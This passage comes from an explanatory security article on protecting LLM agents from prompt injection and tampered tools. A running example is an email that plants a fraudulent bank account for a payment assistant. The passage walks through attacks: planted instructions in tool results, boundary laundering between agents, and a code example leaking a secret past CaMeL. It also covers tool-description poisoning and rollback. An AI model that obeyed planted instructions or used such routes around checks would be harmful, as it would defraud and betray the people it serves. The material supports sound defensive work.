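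The join operator, ⊔, gives the more restrictive of two labels, so T ⊔ U = U, and a result is trusted only if every input was. Before a call runs, a policy checks whether the tool accepts the labels on its arguments. The policy for `send_payment` might require a trusted amount and account but accept any text for the bank statement.

| Value | Source | Label | Acceptable as the destination account? |
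|---|---|---|---|
| 20443321 | Approved invoice list | Trusted | Yes |
| 20449078 | Email | Untrusted | No |
| An account chosen by comparing the list with the email | Both | Untrusted | No |

Labels can also protect secrets. A confidentiality label might list the people who may read a value, and only people on both lists may read anything made from two values. Suppose Dana and Northfield may read Northfield's invoice, while Dana and a rival supplier may read the rival's prices. Only Dana may read a message that draws on both, so the policy blocks sending it to Northfield. The policy still allows an email to Northfield about its invoice, which the session-wide limit in Liu's tests could not guarantee.

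Tracking where data came from is difficult once it passes through a language model, because software cannot reliably work out which words in the prompt led to which words in the output. If the prompt contains both the approved list and the email, the system has to treat everything the model writes next as untrusted to be safe, including the correct account number. Costa and colleagues tested this approach on AgentDojo with an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. The checks stopped the attacks, but the agent completed only 37.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% without them. Later designs reduce this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls.

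### Filling an argument and choosing a call

Untrusted data can fill an argument, as when the email supplies the account number for a payment Dana has already ordered. Programmers call this data flow. Untrusted data can also decide which call the agent makes, which they call control flow. If the email said to forward the whole mailbox to an outsider and the assistant did so, the email would have added a step Dana never wanted.

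A strict policy for consequential calls covers both. Costa and colleagues allow such a call only if

ℓ<sub>call</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>n</sub> = T

where ℓ<sub>call</sub> is the label on the decision to make the call and the others are the labels on its arguments. A looser policy for sending messages could require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but let the body contain untrusted text. Otherwise the assistant could never send anybody a summary of an email.

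Protecting control flow alone is easier. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant commits to a plan to read the schedule and then email the boss. A planted calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, but it can rewrite the body of the email. Dana's assistant could likewise follow a correct plan to read the list, read the mail and pay, and still take the account number from the email.

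### The Dual LLM pattern

The main designs go back to a blog post by Simon Willison, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the calls and passes data between the models.

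If Dana asks for a summary of her latest email, the process goes like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model, which sees only the name `$VAR1`, asks the quarantined model to summarize it.
3. The controller inserts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to Dana.

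An instruction in the email can spoil the summary but cannot reach the model that has the tools. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Users could also paste a planted instruction into their own requests.

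Two years later, researchers pointed out another weakness in the pattern, which protects the choice of tool calls but not their arguments. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to extract the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an instruction in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead.

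### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, developed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere to defend against prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first credible defense he had seen that didn't rely on adding more AI.

The privileged model writes a whole program in advance. For Dana's request, a simplified version might look like this:

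```python
invoices = list_approved_invoices()
mail = read_mail()

for inv in invoices:
    disputed = query_quarantined_llm(
        f"Is invoice {inv.number} disputed or credited? {mail}",
        output_schema=bool,
    )
    if not disputed:
        send_payment(
            invoice=inv.number,
            amount_eur=inv.amount_eur,
            account=inv.supplier_account,
        )
```

1. The privileged model reads Dana's request and the tool descriptions and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any mail.
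2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each result with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
3. Where the program needs to understand some text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must answer in the specified format. Here it can only answer yes or no.
4. The interpreter gives every new value the tags of the values it came from.
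5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks Dana.

This program takes the account number from the approved list, so the planted number can't end up in the payment. If Dana had asked the assistant to use the bank details in Northfield's latest email, the program would have extracted the number from that email. The number would then have carried the email's tag, and the policy could have stopped the payment.

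The yes-or-no answer is harder to handle because it comes from the mail and decides whether `send_payment` runs. A policy that requires a fully trusted decision would block every payment in the program, so the company has to decide that it can accept one untrusted yes or no per invoice. The outsider could then delay a payment by inventing a dispute. He might also hide another supplier's genuine dispute, because the quarantined model reads all the mail together. Having the model read each message separately would prevent him from hiding other suppliers' disputes.

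### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In the most recent test, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to groups of cooperating agents and ran it with five models. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, is a co-author. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. GPT-4.1 improved the most, with its attack success rate falling from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which may only mean that AgentDojo's fixed attacks are too weak for it.

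On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle results it has never seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool description, a one-time job for each set of tools.

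These tests used no data policies, so they covered only the protection of control flow. CaMeL's policy checks would catch a wrong account number, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed.

### FIDES keeps the ordinary loop

In Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, the model still chooses one call at a time, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. The model sees most results, and FIDES hides one only if its label is more restrictive than the label of the conversation so far. Dana's assistant would see the approved list in full, but it would see a variable name such as `#read_mail_0.body` in place of the email's text.

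The model can pass that variable to a tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable's text directly, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks later calls, such as payments, that need a trusted decision.

FIDES labels can also include a value's type. A yes or no carries one bit of information, a choice from a short list carries a little more, and free text can carry a complete set of planted instructions. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes or no and refuse untrusted text, which is the decision Dana's company had to make about disputes. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

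| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These figures are the shares of tasks GPT-4o completed when it was not under attack. FIDES did better than the ordinary agent with checks in every setting except travel, where many tools were safe to use with untrusted text. It still failed a large share of the tasks an unprotected agent could complete. Using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. Each question to the isolated model also adds time and tokens, which the researchers had not tried to reduce.

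Costa and colleagues found that no attack succeeded with the checks on, excluding a few that AgentDojo misjudged. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the ordinary agent. But the researchers had labeled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, so the result shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right. A company would have to work out for itself which fields an outsider can write to.

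### ACE plans before it sees the tools

CaMeL and FIDES both trust tool descriptions, which a malicious server can poison. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, remove that assumption by planning in stages:

1. A model reads only the user's request and writes a plan with imaginary tools, such as a "document loader" and a "text summarizer".
2. A second stage matches each imaginary tool with installed ones. It considers one pair at a time, so a malicious description cannot argue against a competing tool.
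3. Software checks the finished plan for forbidden flows, such as bank details going to an email tool that is not cleared for them, and rejects it before anything runs.
4. Each tool runs in its own container with only the permissions it needs.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) brings a similar check before execution to CaMeL, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.

ACE never puts a tool's output into the prompts of its planning models. It never ran an attacker's tool in 1,054 test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect injection. It completed 75.2% of the tasks with its best pair of models. The benchmark's security score counts only calls to the attacker's tools, which a fixed plan rules out, so it doesn't cover fraud like Dana's, which uses the right tool with the wrong account. ACE's flow check also depends on the user to label every source, and it misses leaks from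 any source the user doesn't label.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it relies on | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text cannot add calls to the program, and policies can restrict arguments | Correct policies and honest tool descriptions | Steps that the program did not provide for |
| FIDES | No call runs if its labels break the policy | Correct labels and honest tool descriptions | Consequential calls after the model has read untrusted text |
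| ACE | Neither tool descriptions nor tool results can change the original plan | Correct labels from the user | Steps that a planning model would have to choose by reading a result |

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they ask which useful agents people can build safely now. Their starting principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to apply this principle, each of which leaves some tasks the agent can't do.

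| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | Reacting to anything it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads any data | Change the arguments | Adding steps in response to data |
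| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document | Free comparison of several documents |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planning model handles only variable names | Distort the values in those variables | Planning based on the full text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Distort values, unless a policy stops them | Steps outside the program |
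| Context minimization | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the first action, but not the wording of the answer | Using details of the request in the answer |

The last pattern guards against hostile text from users, such as a customer trying to talk a sales chatbot into a discount. The others mainly guard against hostile text in documents and tool results. Dana's company could combine two of them, using a separate model call to check each email for disputes and a fixed plan for the payments.

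### When an email has to decide the next step

Suppose Dana tells the assistant to do whatever Northfield asks in its latest email. Costa and colleagues call this a data-dependent task. If *S*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that complete the task when the mailbox and other records contain *d*, the task is data independent only when

⋂<sub>d</sub> S(d) ≠ ∅

At least one sequence must work whatever the data turns out to be. Paying the approved invoices nearly meets this requirement, except for the check for disputes. No single sequence could work for every email Northfield might send.

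Such tasks made up 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks but only 5% of its office tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES's policy blocks the resulting payments because an outsider could have written the file, so some of the tasks FIDES fails are ones it was meant to stop.

A fixed menu of options can recover part of that work. An isolated model could read Northfield's email and choose whether to send a copy of the invoice, confirm the payment date or pass the message to Dana. The main model would receive only the choice. In CaMeL, each option would be a branch of the program. The outsider can still influence which option the assistant takes, so every option must be safe even if the outsider picks it. If the email asks for something that isn't on the menu, the assistant has to hand the decision to Dana or give up the guarantee.

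### False data in the right format

A format check would accept 20449078 because it looks like any other account number. The policy blocks it only because of the source recorded in its label. A genuine notice from Northfield about a new account would arrive by the same route and carry the same label, so source tracking would block both, and a person would have to find out which one is true.

A value with a trusted label can still be false. If a colleague has copied the outsider's number into the supplier record, `list_approved_invoices` will return it with a trusted label, because the software has no information about where the colleague got it.

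Raising a label from untrusted to trusted is called endorsement, and it requires a good reason, such as a phone call confirming a supplier's new account. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit instruction in their programming language so that reviewers can find every use of it. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might endorse a document after an injection classifier clears it, but they warn against weakening the guarantee this way.

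### Leaks through choices and timing

An agent can reveal a secret without copying it into a message. Suppose it emails a supplier "We will pay today" only when the company has more than €100,000 in the bank. The email contains no figures, but a supplier who knows the rule learns that the balance is above €100,000.

FIDES doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers only data that the agent passes directly into a call. An observer may still learn something from the order or timing of the calls, or from the size of the network packets. Costa and colleagues chose this guarantee because a stricter one would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

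CaMeL does track secrets through choices, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. This program shows the kind of case they describe:

```python
rich = True
tmp = True
if account.balance > 100000:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@mail.example", "The balance is high")
```

CaMeL would block the email if the program tested the balance directly before sending it. Here the balance affects the email indirectly, through `tmp` and `rich`. When the balance is high, `tmp` gets a secret label and becomes false, so the program skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL labels a variable only when a line that assigns to it runs, so `rich` keeps its public label and CaMeL allows the email, even though the value of `rich` now reveals the secret.

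A second gap is that CaMeL doesn't track the ordinary Python code outside its interpreter that reruns a blocked program. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so enough reruns could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

The outsider would have trouble exploiting the first gap, because the privileged model writes the program without reading his email. Both gaps still undermine any claim that no secret can escape. Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation carries labels along. They used a proof checker to verify that secret inputs cannot affect what a public observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. Their agent completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

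Software can also look for hidden influence after an agent has run. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches the run's records for copied text and for less direct effects on the agent's decisions. It could help Dana's company investigate a fraud, but because it works offline, it could not stop the payment.

### Labels lost between agents

An agent can also lose the labels when it gives work to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the first to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The second agent fetched the records from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address, and both agents kept to their programs.

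The first agent then put the summary into its instructions for the third. CaMeL treats an agent's instructions as trusted, so the third agent's privileged model read the planted text as part of its user's request. It wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source has this weakness if the agents can freely pass results in their instructions.

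The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. Dana's assistant could tell a payment agent to "pay this invoice to this account" and attach the two values as labeled variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction whose text depends on a tool's output. This reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to none in the AgentDojo tests, but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points. The 0.2% probably understates the problem, since AgentDojo's attacks were not written to exploit the handover between agents.

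### Who uses these designs

According to an article in SC World, no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern by August 2026, and no version of CaMeL was ready for production. The harnesses it names are Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The author, who works for the security company Sophos, doesn't explain how they checked, and a company could use such a design internally without announcing it. Still, the 2026 studies of CaMeL tested experimental software, which is consistent with the article. Microsoft has published a tutorial for FIDES, but that isn't evidence that any product uses it.

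The test results suggest why adoption has been slow. A company would have to label its data sources, describe the output of every tool and write policies, and its agents would then complete fewer tasks. SC World reports that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful.

A company can apply the same idea to a single dangerous argument without any of these systems. If `send_payment` took only an invoice number, and ordinary software filled in the amount and account from the approved invoice, the model could not supply a wrong account number.

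## How an agent can check the tool

A correct payment call can still go wrong at the other end. Dana's company relies on the payment server to send the money where the call directs it, and on `read_mail` and `list_approved_invoices` to return what the mailbox and the invoice system really contain. The company can check four separate properties of a tool:

| Property | Question about `send_payment` | What can help to answer it |
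|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Has the harness reached the server for `mcp.payments.example`? | An HTTPS certificate |
| Publisher | Does this tool come from the payment provider the company chose? | A signature from a key the company already knows |
| Integrity | Are the description and code the ones the company approved? | A stored hash for the description, attestation for the code |
| Honesty | When the tool reports a payment, has the payment happened? | Test calls, or an independent record such as a bank statement |

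An HTTPS certificate confirms only a server's domain name. An outsider could register `payments-mcp.example`, obtain a valid certificate for it and offer a `send_payment` tool with a description copied from the real provider. Metere (2026) makes the same point in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*: "A valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate." The real provider's certificate also stays valid if someone installs different software on the provider's server.

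### Look-alike tools

Dana's company can enter the addresses of its three tool servers by hand, but other agents search a large directory and choose a tool by its description, which anyone can copy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, point out that if *k* impostors copy a genuine tool's description, a program choosing by description finds the genuine tool with probability 1/(*k* + 1), or 11% with eight impostors.

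Tool names can cause the same confusion. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a malicious server that registers a tool under a legitimate tool's name. The client may then call the wrong tool because it doesn't keep each server's names separate or verify where a tool came from.

A registry could guard against both problems by assigning each tool name to one verified publisher and listing that publisher's public key. The harness would then accept the tool only if it had a valid signature that matched the key. Chen and colleagues cite several similar registry designs, but these are research proposals.

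Metere describes a check that needs no central registry. A tool server publishes a short signed document stating how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before the first call, the harness verifies the signature and checks that the signer's key is on the harness's own locked list and that the signer is allowed to vouch for that level of sensitivity. A separate list limits which of the server's tools the model can use.

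According to Metere, this already runs in Enclawed, agent software from Metere's company. But Google's Gmail server, the main example, publishes no such document, so Enclawed relies on its own signed list. That list lets the agent search mail and create drafts but blocks a call to delete everything, even if Google's server offers that tool.

### Signed and pinned descriptions

Pinning a description means storing its hash at approval and comparing it at each later use:

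1. When an administrator approves a tool, the harness puts its name, description and argument schema into a fixed format, computes a hash and stores it.
2. Each time the harness fetches the tool list, it computes the hash again.
3. If the hashes differ, the harness keeps the new description out of the prompt until someone has reviewed it.

This would have caught the server in the WhatsApp demonstration that changed its description after approval, but not one whose description was malicious from the start.

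In *ETDI* (2025), the publisher signs the tool's name, description, schema, version and required permissions, so the client can detect a forged definition. But a publisher can also sign a malicious update, so *ETDI* requires a new version number and the user's renewed approval whenever the definition changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, describes rollback attacks, in which an attacker makes clients return to an old version with a known flaw. The publisher's signature on that version may still be valid, so the client also needs to check the version number.

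*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each server sign a record of every tool *t*:

TAR(t) = Sign(H(def(t)) ‖ version(t) ‖ timestamp ‖ deps(t))

*H*(*def*) is the hash of the tool's definition, *deps* is a hash of the other software it depends on, and ‖ joins the parts. The records go into a log similar to the public logs of website certificates, and the harness checks the record before each call. If the log were public, a publisher would find it harder to show auditors one description and Dana's company another.

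The signing schemes in *ETDI* and the *Formal Security Framework* are proposals, but pinning is already available as an option. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* introduces a program that saves tool definitions inside the application, because a server can otherwise change them without warning. Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, can also hash each tool's description, schema and title. According to a comment in the source code, as displayed by Socket, the application is responsible for storing the approved hashes and responding to a change.

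FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting* gives similar instructions to server developers but doesn't define a standard hash, because some systems need to check only the schema. However, a hash of the schema alone would miss a poisoned description.

### When only the behavior changes

Pinning a tool's description doesn't stop the code behind it from changing. Chen and colleagues sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers for eleven weeks, keeping the version numbers fixed, and seven tools changed their responses. Three were weather tools that returned new content. Another three worded their error messages differently after they were reinstalled, because they accepted a range of versions of another software package. The seventh, which recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, drifted until the difference from its original answers reached the maximum on the researchers' measure.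 None of these changes suggests malice, but they show that a version number is weak evidence of what a tool does.

ProbeID checks behavior directly. At approval it records a tool's responses to as many as 512 test calls. Later it repeats a secret random selection of them and rejects the tool if the responses differ too much. If a changed tool still gives the original answer to a fraction *ρ* of the test calls, the chance that *m* independent random tests all miss the change is

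P(miss) = ρ<sup>m</sup>

Ten tests will almost certainly detect a tool that changes half its answers. If the tool changes one answer in a hundred, even 64 tests miss it about half the time. The choice of tests has to be secret because a server that could identify them could answer those correctly and falsify its other answers.

In an experiment with a working agent, altered tools supplied wrong data in 15 of 16 tasks. ProbeID reduced this to nine, and the remaining errors came from two tools whose tests never triggered the altered behavior. The benchmark scored all the tasks as successful with or without the check, so a user could not have detected the problem from the agent's apparent performance.

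Test calls are better suited to tools that look things up than to tools that act. Testing `send_payment` would move money unless the provider offered a practice system. A tool could also pass every test while secretly copying data elsewhere. To detect hidden actions, *MCPShield*, by Zhou and colleagues, also runs the tool in isolation and records what it does. Agents resisted about 10% of attacks from 76 malicious servers without MCPShield and 95% with it. But it is designed for servers that the user runs, so Dana's company couldn't use it to see what happens on the payment provider's servers.

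### Malicious code with a valid signature

A genuine publisher can release harmful code, either knowingly or because an intruder has altered its software. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a validly signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents. The tool extracted the text, but it also kept data from earlier calls, such as a salary sheet, and hid that data in the next request to the text-recognition service it was allowed to use.

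They tested it against an open-source defense from Meta that limits which files and destinations a tool can reach. In its strongest configuration, the defense blocked every attempt to send data directly to an unapproved address. It missed the hidden salary data every time, because that data went to an approved address.

Aun and colleagues propose germline execution, which starts each call in fresh copies of the tool that have never held user data. Each copy receives only the data that its destination may see, so hidden code has nothing else to leak. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs, while other defenses and a weakened version of their own leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. The method requires correct data labels and control of the machine that runs the tool, and it doesn't stop a tool from returning false results.

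### Attestation of a remote server

For a remote tool, the provider's machine has to supply attestation, which is signed evidence of what software or configuration it is running. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to close a gap in OAuth, which can authorize a call to the payment server without establishing which software will handle it. Someone may have replaced the approved program since Dana logged in, or restored an old version with a known flaw.

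In ACLE-MCP, the harness needs a short-lived permission, called a lease, for each risky call. Dana's payment would work like this:

1. The harness sets the limits of the call, such as the tool, invoice, amount and account, and how recent the evidence must be.
2. The provider's system produces signed evidence of the identity and state of the program that will handle the call. This can cover the program's files, configuration and dependencies.
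3. A separate service, the Verifier, checks the evidence against the provider's policy and signs a result with an expiry time.
4. A lease issuer combines that result with Dana's OAuth authorization, the harness's key and the limits of the call.
5. The harness sends the call with its token, the lease and proof that it holds the key. An Execution Gate in front of the tool checks them all before it lets the tool run.

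The gate's rule is

Allow ⇒ valid OAuth authorization ∧ fresh, acceptable software ∧ call within its limits

Ding and colleagues tested the design with 190 simulated attacks and then removed one part at a time:

| Part removed | Attacks blocked, of 190 | Attacks that succeeded again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | None |
| Proof of the sender's key | 170 | Replayed tokens and leases used by another client |
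| Freshness check | 170 | Software replaced after the check, and reuse of old results |
| Attestation and its link to the lease | 160 | Compromised or substituted software |
| Limits on services the tool may contact | 160 | Calls through undeclared intermediaries |
| Signed receipts for important actions | 150 | Missing or forged receipts |

The gate blocked more attacks when it required fresher evidence. When it accepted evidence up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every simulated attack that replaced the software after the check. With a limit of 500 milliseconds, it blocked 60%, and with five seconds, it blocked none. Those percentages depend on the delays in the simulation, but they show why one check at the start of a session isn't enough.

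A second test used six kinds of misuse by an agent, such as calling the wrong tool or taking steps in the wrong order. ACLE-MCP stopped all six, but a system that checked the details of each call without attestation stopped five, so the first test is better evidence for attestation itself. In the second test, ACLE-MCP raised the 95th-percentile response time from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds, using simulated attestation on a local system.

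The prototype can also check evidence from a software version of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records and signs hashes of what a machine loads at startup. That evidence didn't cover all of the system's claims about a program. The researchers tested only their own attacks, so the results show that the design can work but not how it would perform at a real payment provider.

ACLE-MCP also depends on the provider to run the Execution Gate honestly and prevent calls from bypassing it. It protects Dana's company if an intruder has altered the payment program, but not if the provider is dishonest. Attestation also doesn't show that the approved program is free of flaws. Someone has to review the program before it is approved, and an outside customer may never see its code.

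As with a signed payment, the limits in the lease stop the payment to account 20449078 only if the harness takes the account number from the approved invoice list. Ding and colleagues exclude prompt injection and the agent's planning mistakes from the system's scope.

### Binding an agent to its tools

An agent can also become less trustworthy when somebody adds a tool to it or replaces one. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, puts a hash of the agent's complete tool set into the agent's certificate. The hash covers each tool's name, version, permissions and code. Before granting access, a verifier computes the current hash and requires

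H(current tools) = H(tools in the certificate)

If somebody gives the accounts assistant a web browser, the hashes no longer match and the assistant loses access until it gets a new certificate. The workload certificates described earlier don't include these hashes. For a closed-source tool, Zhou's hash covers only the public name, version and schema, so the payment provider could change the tool's code without changing the hash. ACLE-MCP's attestation could detect that change, but it doesn't check what other tools the assistant has.

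Zhou also proposes checking behavior by reproduction. A verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the outputs. If a substituted model passes *n* independent, randomly chosen tests, then with confidence 1 − *α* the share of prompts on which it would fail the comparison is at most

ε = 1 − α<sup>1/n</sup>

With 100 tests and 99% confidence, *ε* is 4.5%. The test works best when a model gives nearly the same output each time. With settings meant to minimize randomness, repeated outputs matched in 98.7% of character positions for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Outputs from different models matched in 11.4% of positions on average, so a substitute for Kimi would be hard to detect with this measure.

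ACLE-MCP checks the provider's software before the tool runs, and reproduction checks the agent's model afterwards, but neither would reliably catch Dana's fraud. The recorded input includes the planted email, so the genuine model could well propose the same wrong payment again, and the matching output would pass. Zhou claims only that signed records can help investigators trace text planted in tool results, not that the system prevents that text from having an effect.

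### Attacks that each check removes

| Check | Attack it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS certificate | An impostor answering at the real server's domain | A look-alike tool at its own domain |
| List of known publishers and their keys | A look-alike from an unknown publisher | A malicious or compromised publisher |
| Pinned description | A description changed after approval | Different code behind the same description |
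| Secret test calls | Changes that affect the tested responses | Rare changes and hidden actions |
| Germline execution | Leaks of data that a destination may not see | False results |
| Fresh attestation | Substituted or outdated software | Flaws in the approved software |
| Tool hash in the agent's certificate | Tools added to the agent without approval | Hidden changes to closed-source tools |

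### Why tool results remain untrusted

Suppose `read_mail` passes every check that applies to it. The harness has reached the right domain, the description hasn't changed, and fresh attestation shows the server is running the approved program. When the assistant asks for new mail, the server still returns the planted email exactly as the outsider wrote it.

The server accurately returned an email that is in the mailbox. A mail program that altered or withheld messages that seemed false would be less reliable, and it would have no way to check whether Northfield had changed banks. The GitHub demonstration likewise used GitHub's official server, which correctly returned a bug report that an attacker had written.

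Attestation can still help the software that labels data by source. A genuine mail server can report which address a message came from and whether it came from outside the company, and an attacker can't change that report by tampering with the server's code. The harness should base the label on who could have written the message, not on how well it has verified the server.

The approved invoice list deserves more trust than the email because only authorized employees can change it, and attestation gives the company more reason to believe that the server returned the list unaltered. No check on `read_mail` can make the account number in the email as trustworthy, because anyone can send email to the accounts mailbox.

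## One payment request through a complete zero-trust design

Dana's company can now apply the separate checks to a single payment. Their order matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, the company can't apply its rule about supplier accounts until it has identified which agent is calling and on whose behalf. The rule also achieves nothing if the assistant can reach the payment server by another route.

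In this design, the company runs a login service, a credential proxy that alone holds the payment token, and a log server that the assistant cannot reach. The payment provider runs its own server. The table traces the legitimate payment of €8,200 for invoice 4417.

| Step | Component | Input | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Login service | Dana's security key | This is Dana, who works in accounts payable |
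| 2 | SPIRE, which issues workload identities | Properties of the running harness | This program is the accounts assistant, so it gets a one-hour certificate |
| 3 | Login service | Dana's login and the assistant's certificate | The assistant may act for Dana at the proxy for ten minutes |
| 4 | Harness | Tool lists from the three servers | The hashes match the approved ones, so the model may see the descriptions |
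| 5 | Isolated model | Each supplier email, read separately | Nobody disputes invoice 4417 |
| 6 | Main model | Dana's request, the approved list and the yes-or-no answer | Propose paying €8,200 to account 20443321 |
| 7 | Harness | Labels on the call's arguments | The amount and account come from the approved list, so the call may leave |
| 8 | Proxy | The call, the certificate and the token | The assistant is calling, for Dana, with a current token |
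| 9 | Policy decision point | The call and the company's own invoice record | The amount and account match, so permit the payment |
| 10 | Proxy | The permission from step 9 | Mark the invoice as in progress, add the payment token and forward the call |
| 11 | Payment server | The payment token and proof of possession | The token is valid here and covers €8,200, so pay |
| 12 | Log server | Records from the proxy and the payment server | Store both, and raise an alarm if they disagree |

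Language models make decisions only in steps 5 and 6. They can still do harm there, since the isolated model could miss a real dispute and the main model could propose a payment nobody wants. But neither model can send money, because ordinary software makes every decision from step 7 onward.

Steps 7 and 9 both check the account number, but each works in cases where the other fails. The label check can handle arguments that have no record to compare with, such as the text of a message. If someone has mislabeled a data source, the comparison with the invoice record still works. The payment server's limit in step 11 is cruder. If an intruder took over the proxy, the provider would still refuse any payment above €10,000, but it would accept many smaller ones.

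The provider's log should include the names of both Dana and the assistant. To make this possible, the proxy has to exchange the ten-minute token for a payment token that contains both names, and the provider has to support the exchange. Otherwise, the log will show only that Dana's company paid, and investigators will need the proxy's records to find out who requested the payment.

### Five attacks on the design

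| Attack | What still looks valid | What stops it | What could defeat that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email asks for payment to account 20449078 | The certificate, the token and the tools | The isolated model can return only yes or no. If the number gets into the call anyway, steps 7 and 9 reject it | A colleague who copies the number into the supplier record |
| A thief copies the assistant's token | The issuer, the audience and the expiry time | The proxy also requires the assistant's private key | An intruder who controls the running harness |
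| A server changes a tool's description after approval | The domain name and the HTTPS certificate | The hash no longer matches in step 4 | New code behind the old description |
| The message on Northfield's payment contains a rival's prices | The caller, the user, the amount and the account | The label on the message doesn't allow Northfield to read it | A missing label, or a secret revealed by which action the agent takes |
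| The approved list contains a fraudulent invoice | Everything | Nothing in the design | |

The confidential message is the most awkward of the attacks that the design can stop, because blocking it also blocks harmless messages. A bank transfer usually has a short text field for the recipient, and the payment policy lets the assistant fill it in freely. The main model has read the whole approved list, which includes what the company pays other suppliers. The labeling rule treats anything the model writes afterward as possibly containing that information, so the label blocks even "Invoice 4417, thank you". The company can avoid this by having ordinary software, rather than the model, write the invoice number in the field.

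In the last attack, someone bills the company for paper that nobody ordered, and a busy manager approves the invoice. `list_approved_invoices` returns it with a trusted label. The account in the call matches the account on record because both came from the same false invoice. If the supplier is new, the company's rules send the first payment to a person for review, but that person sees an approved invoice and a matching account.

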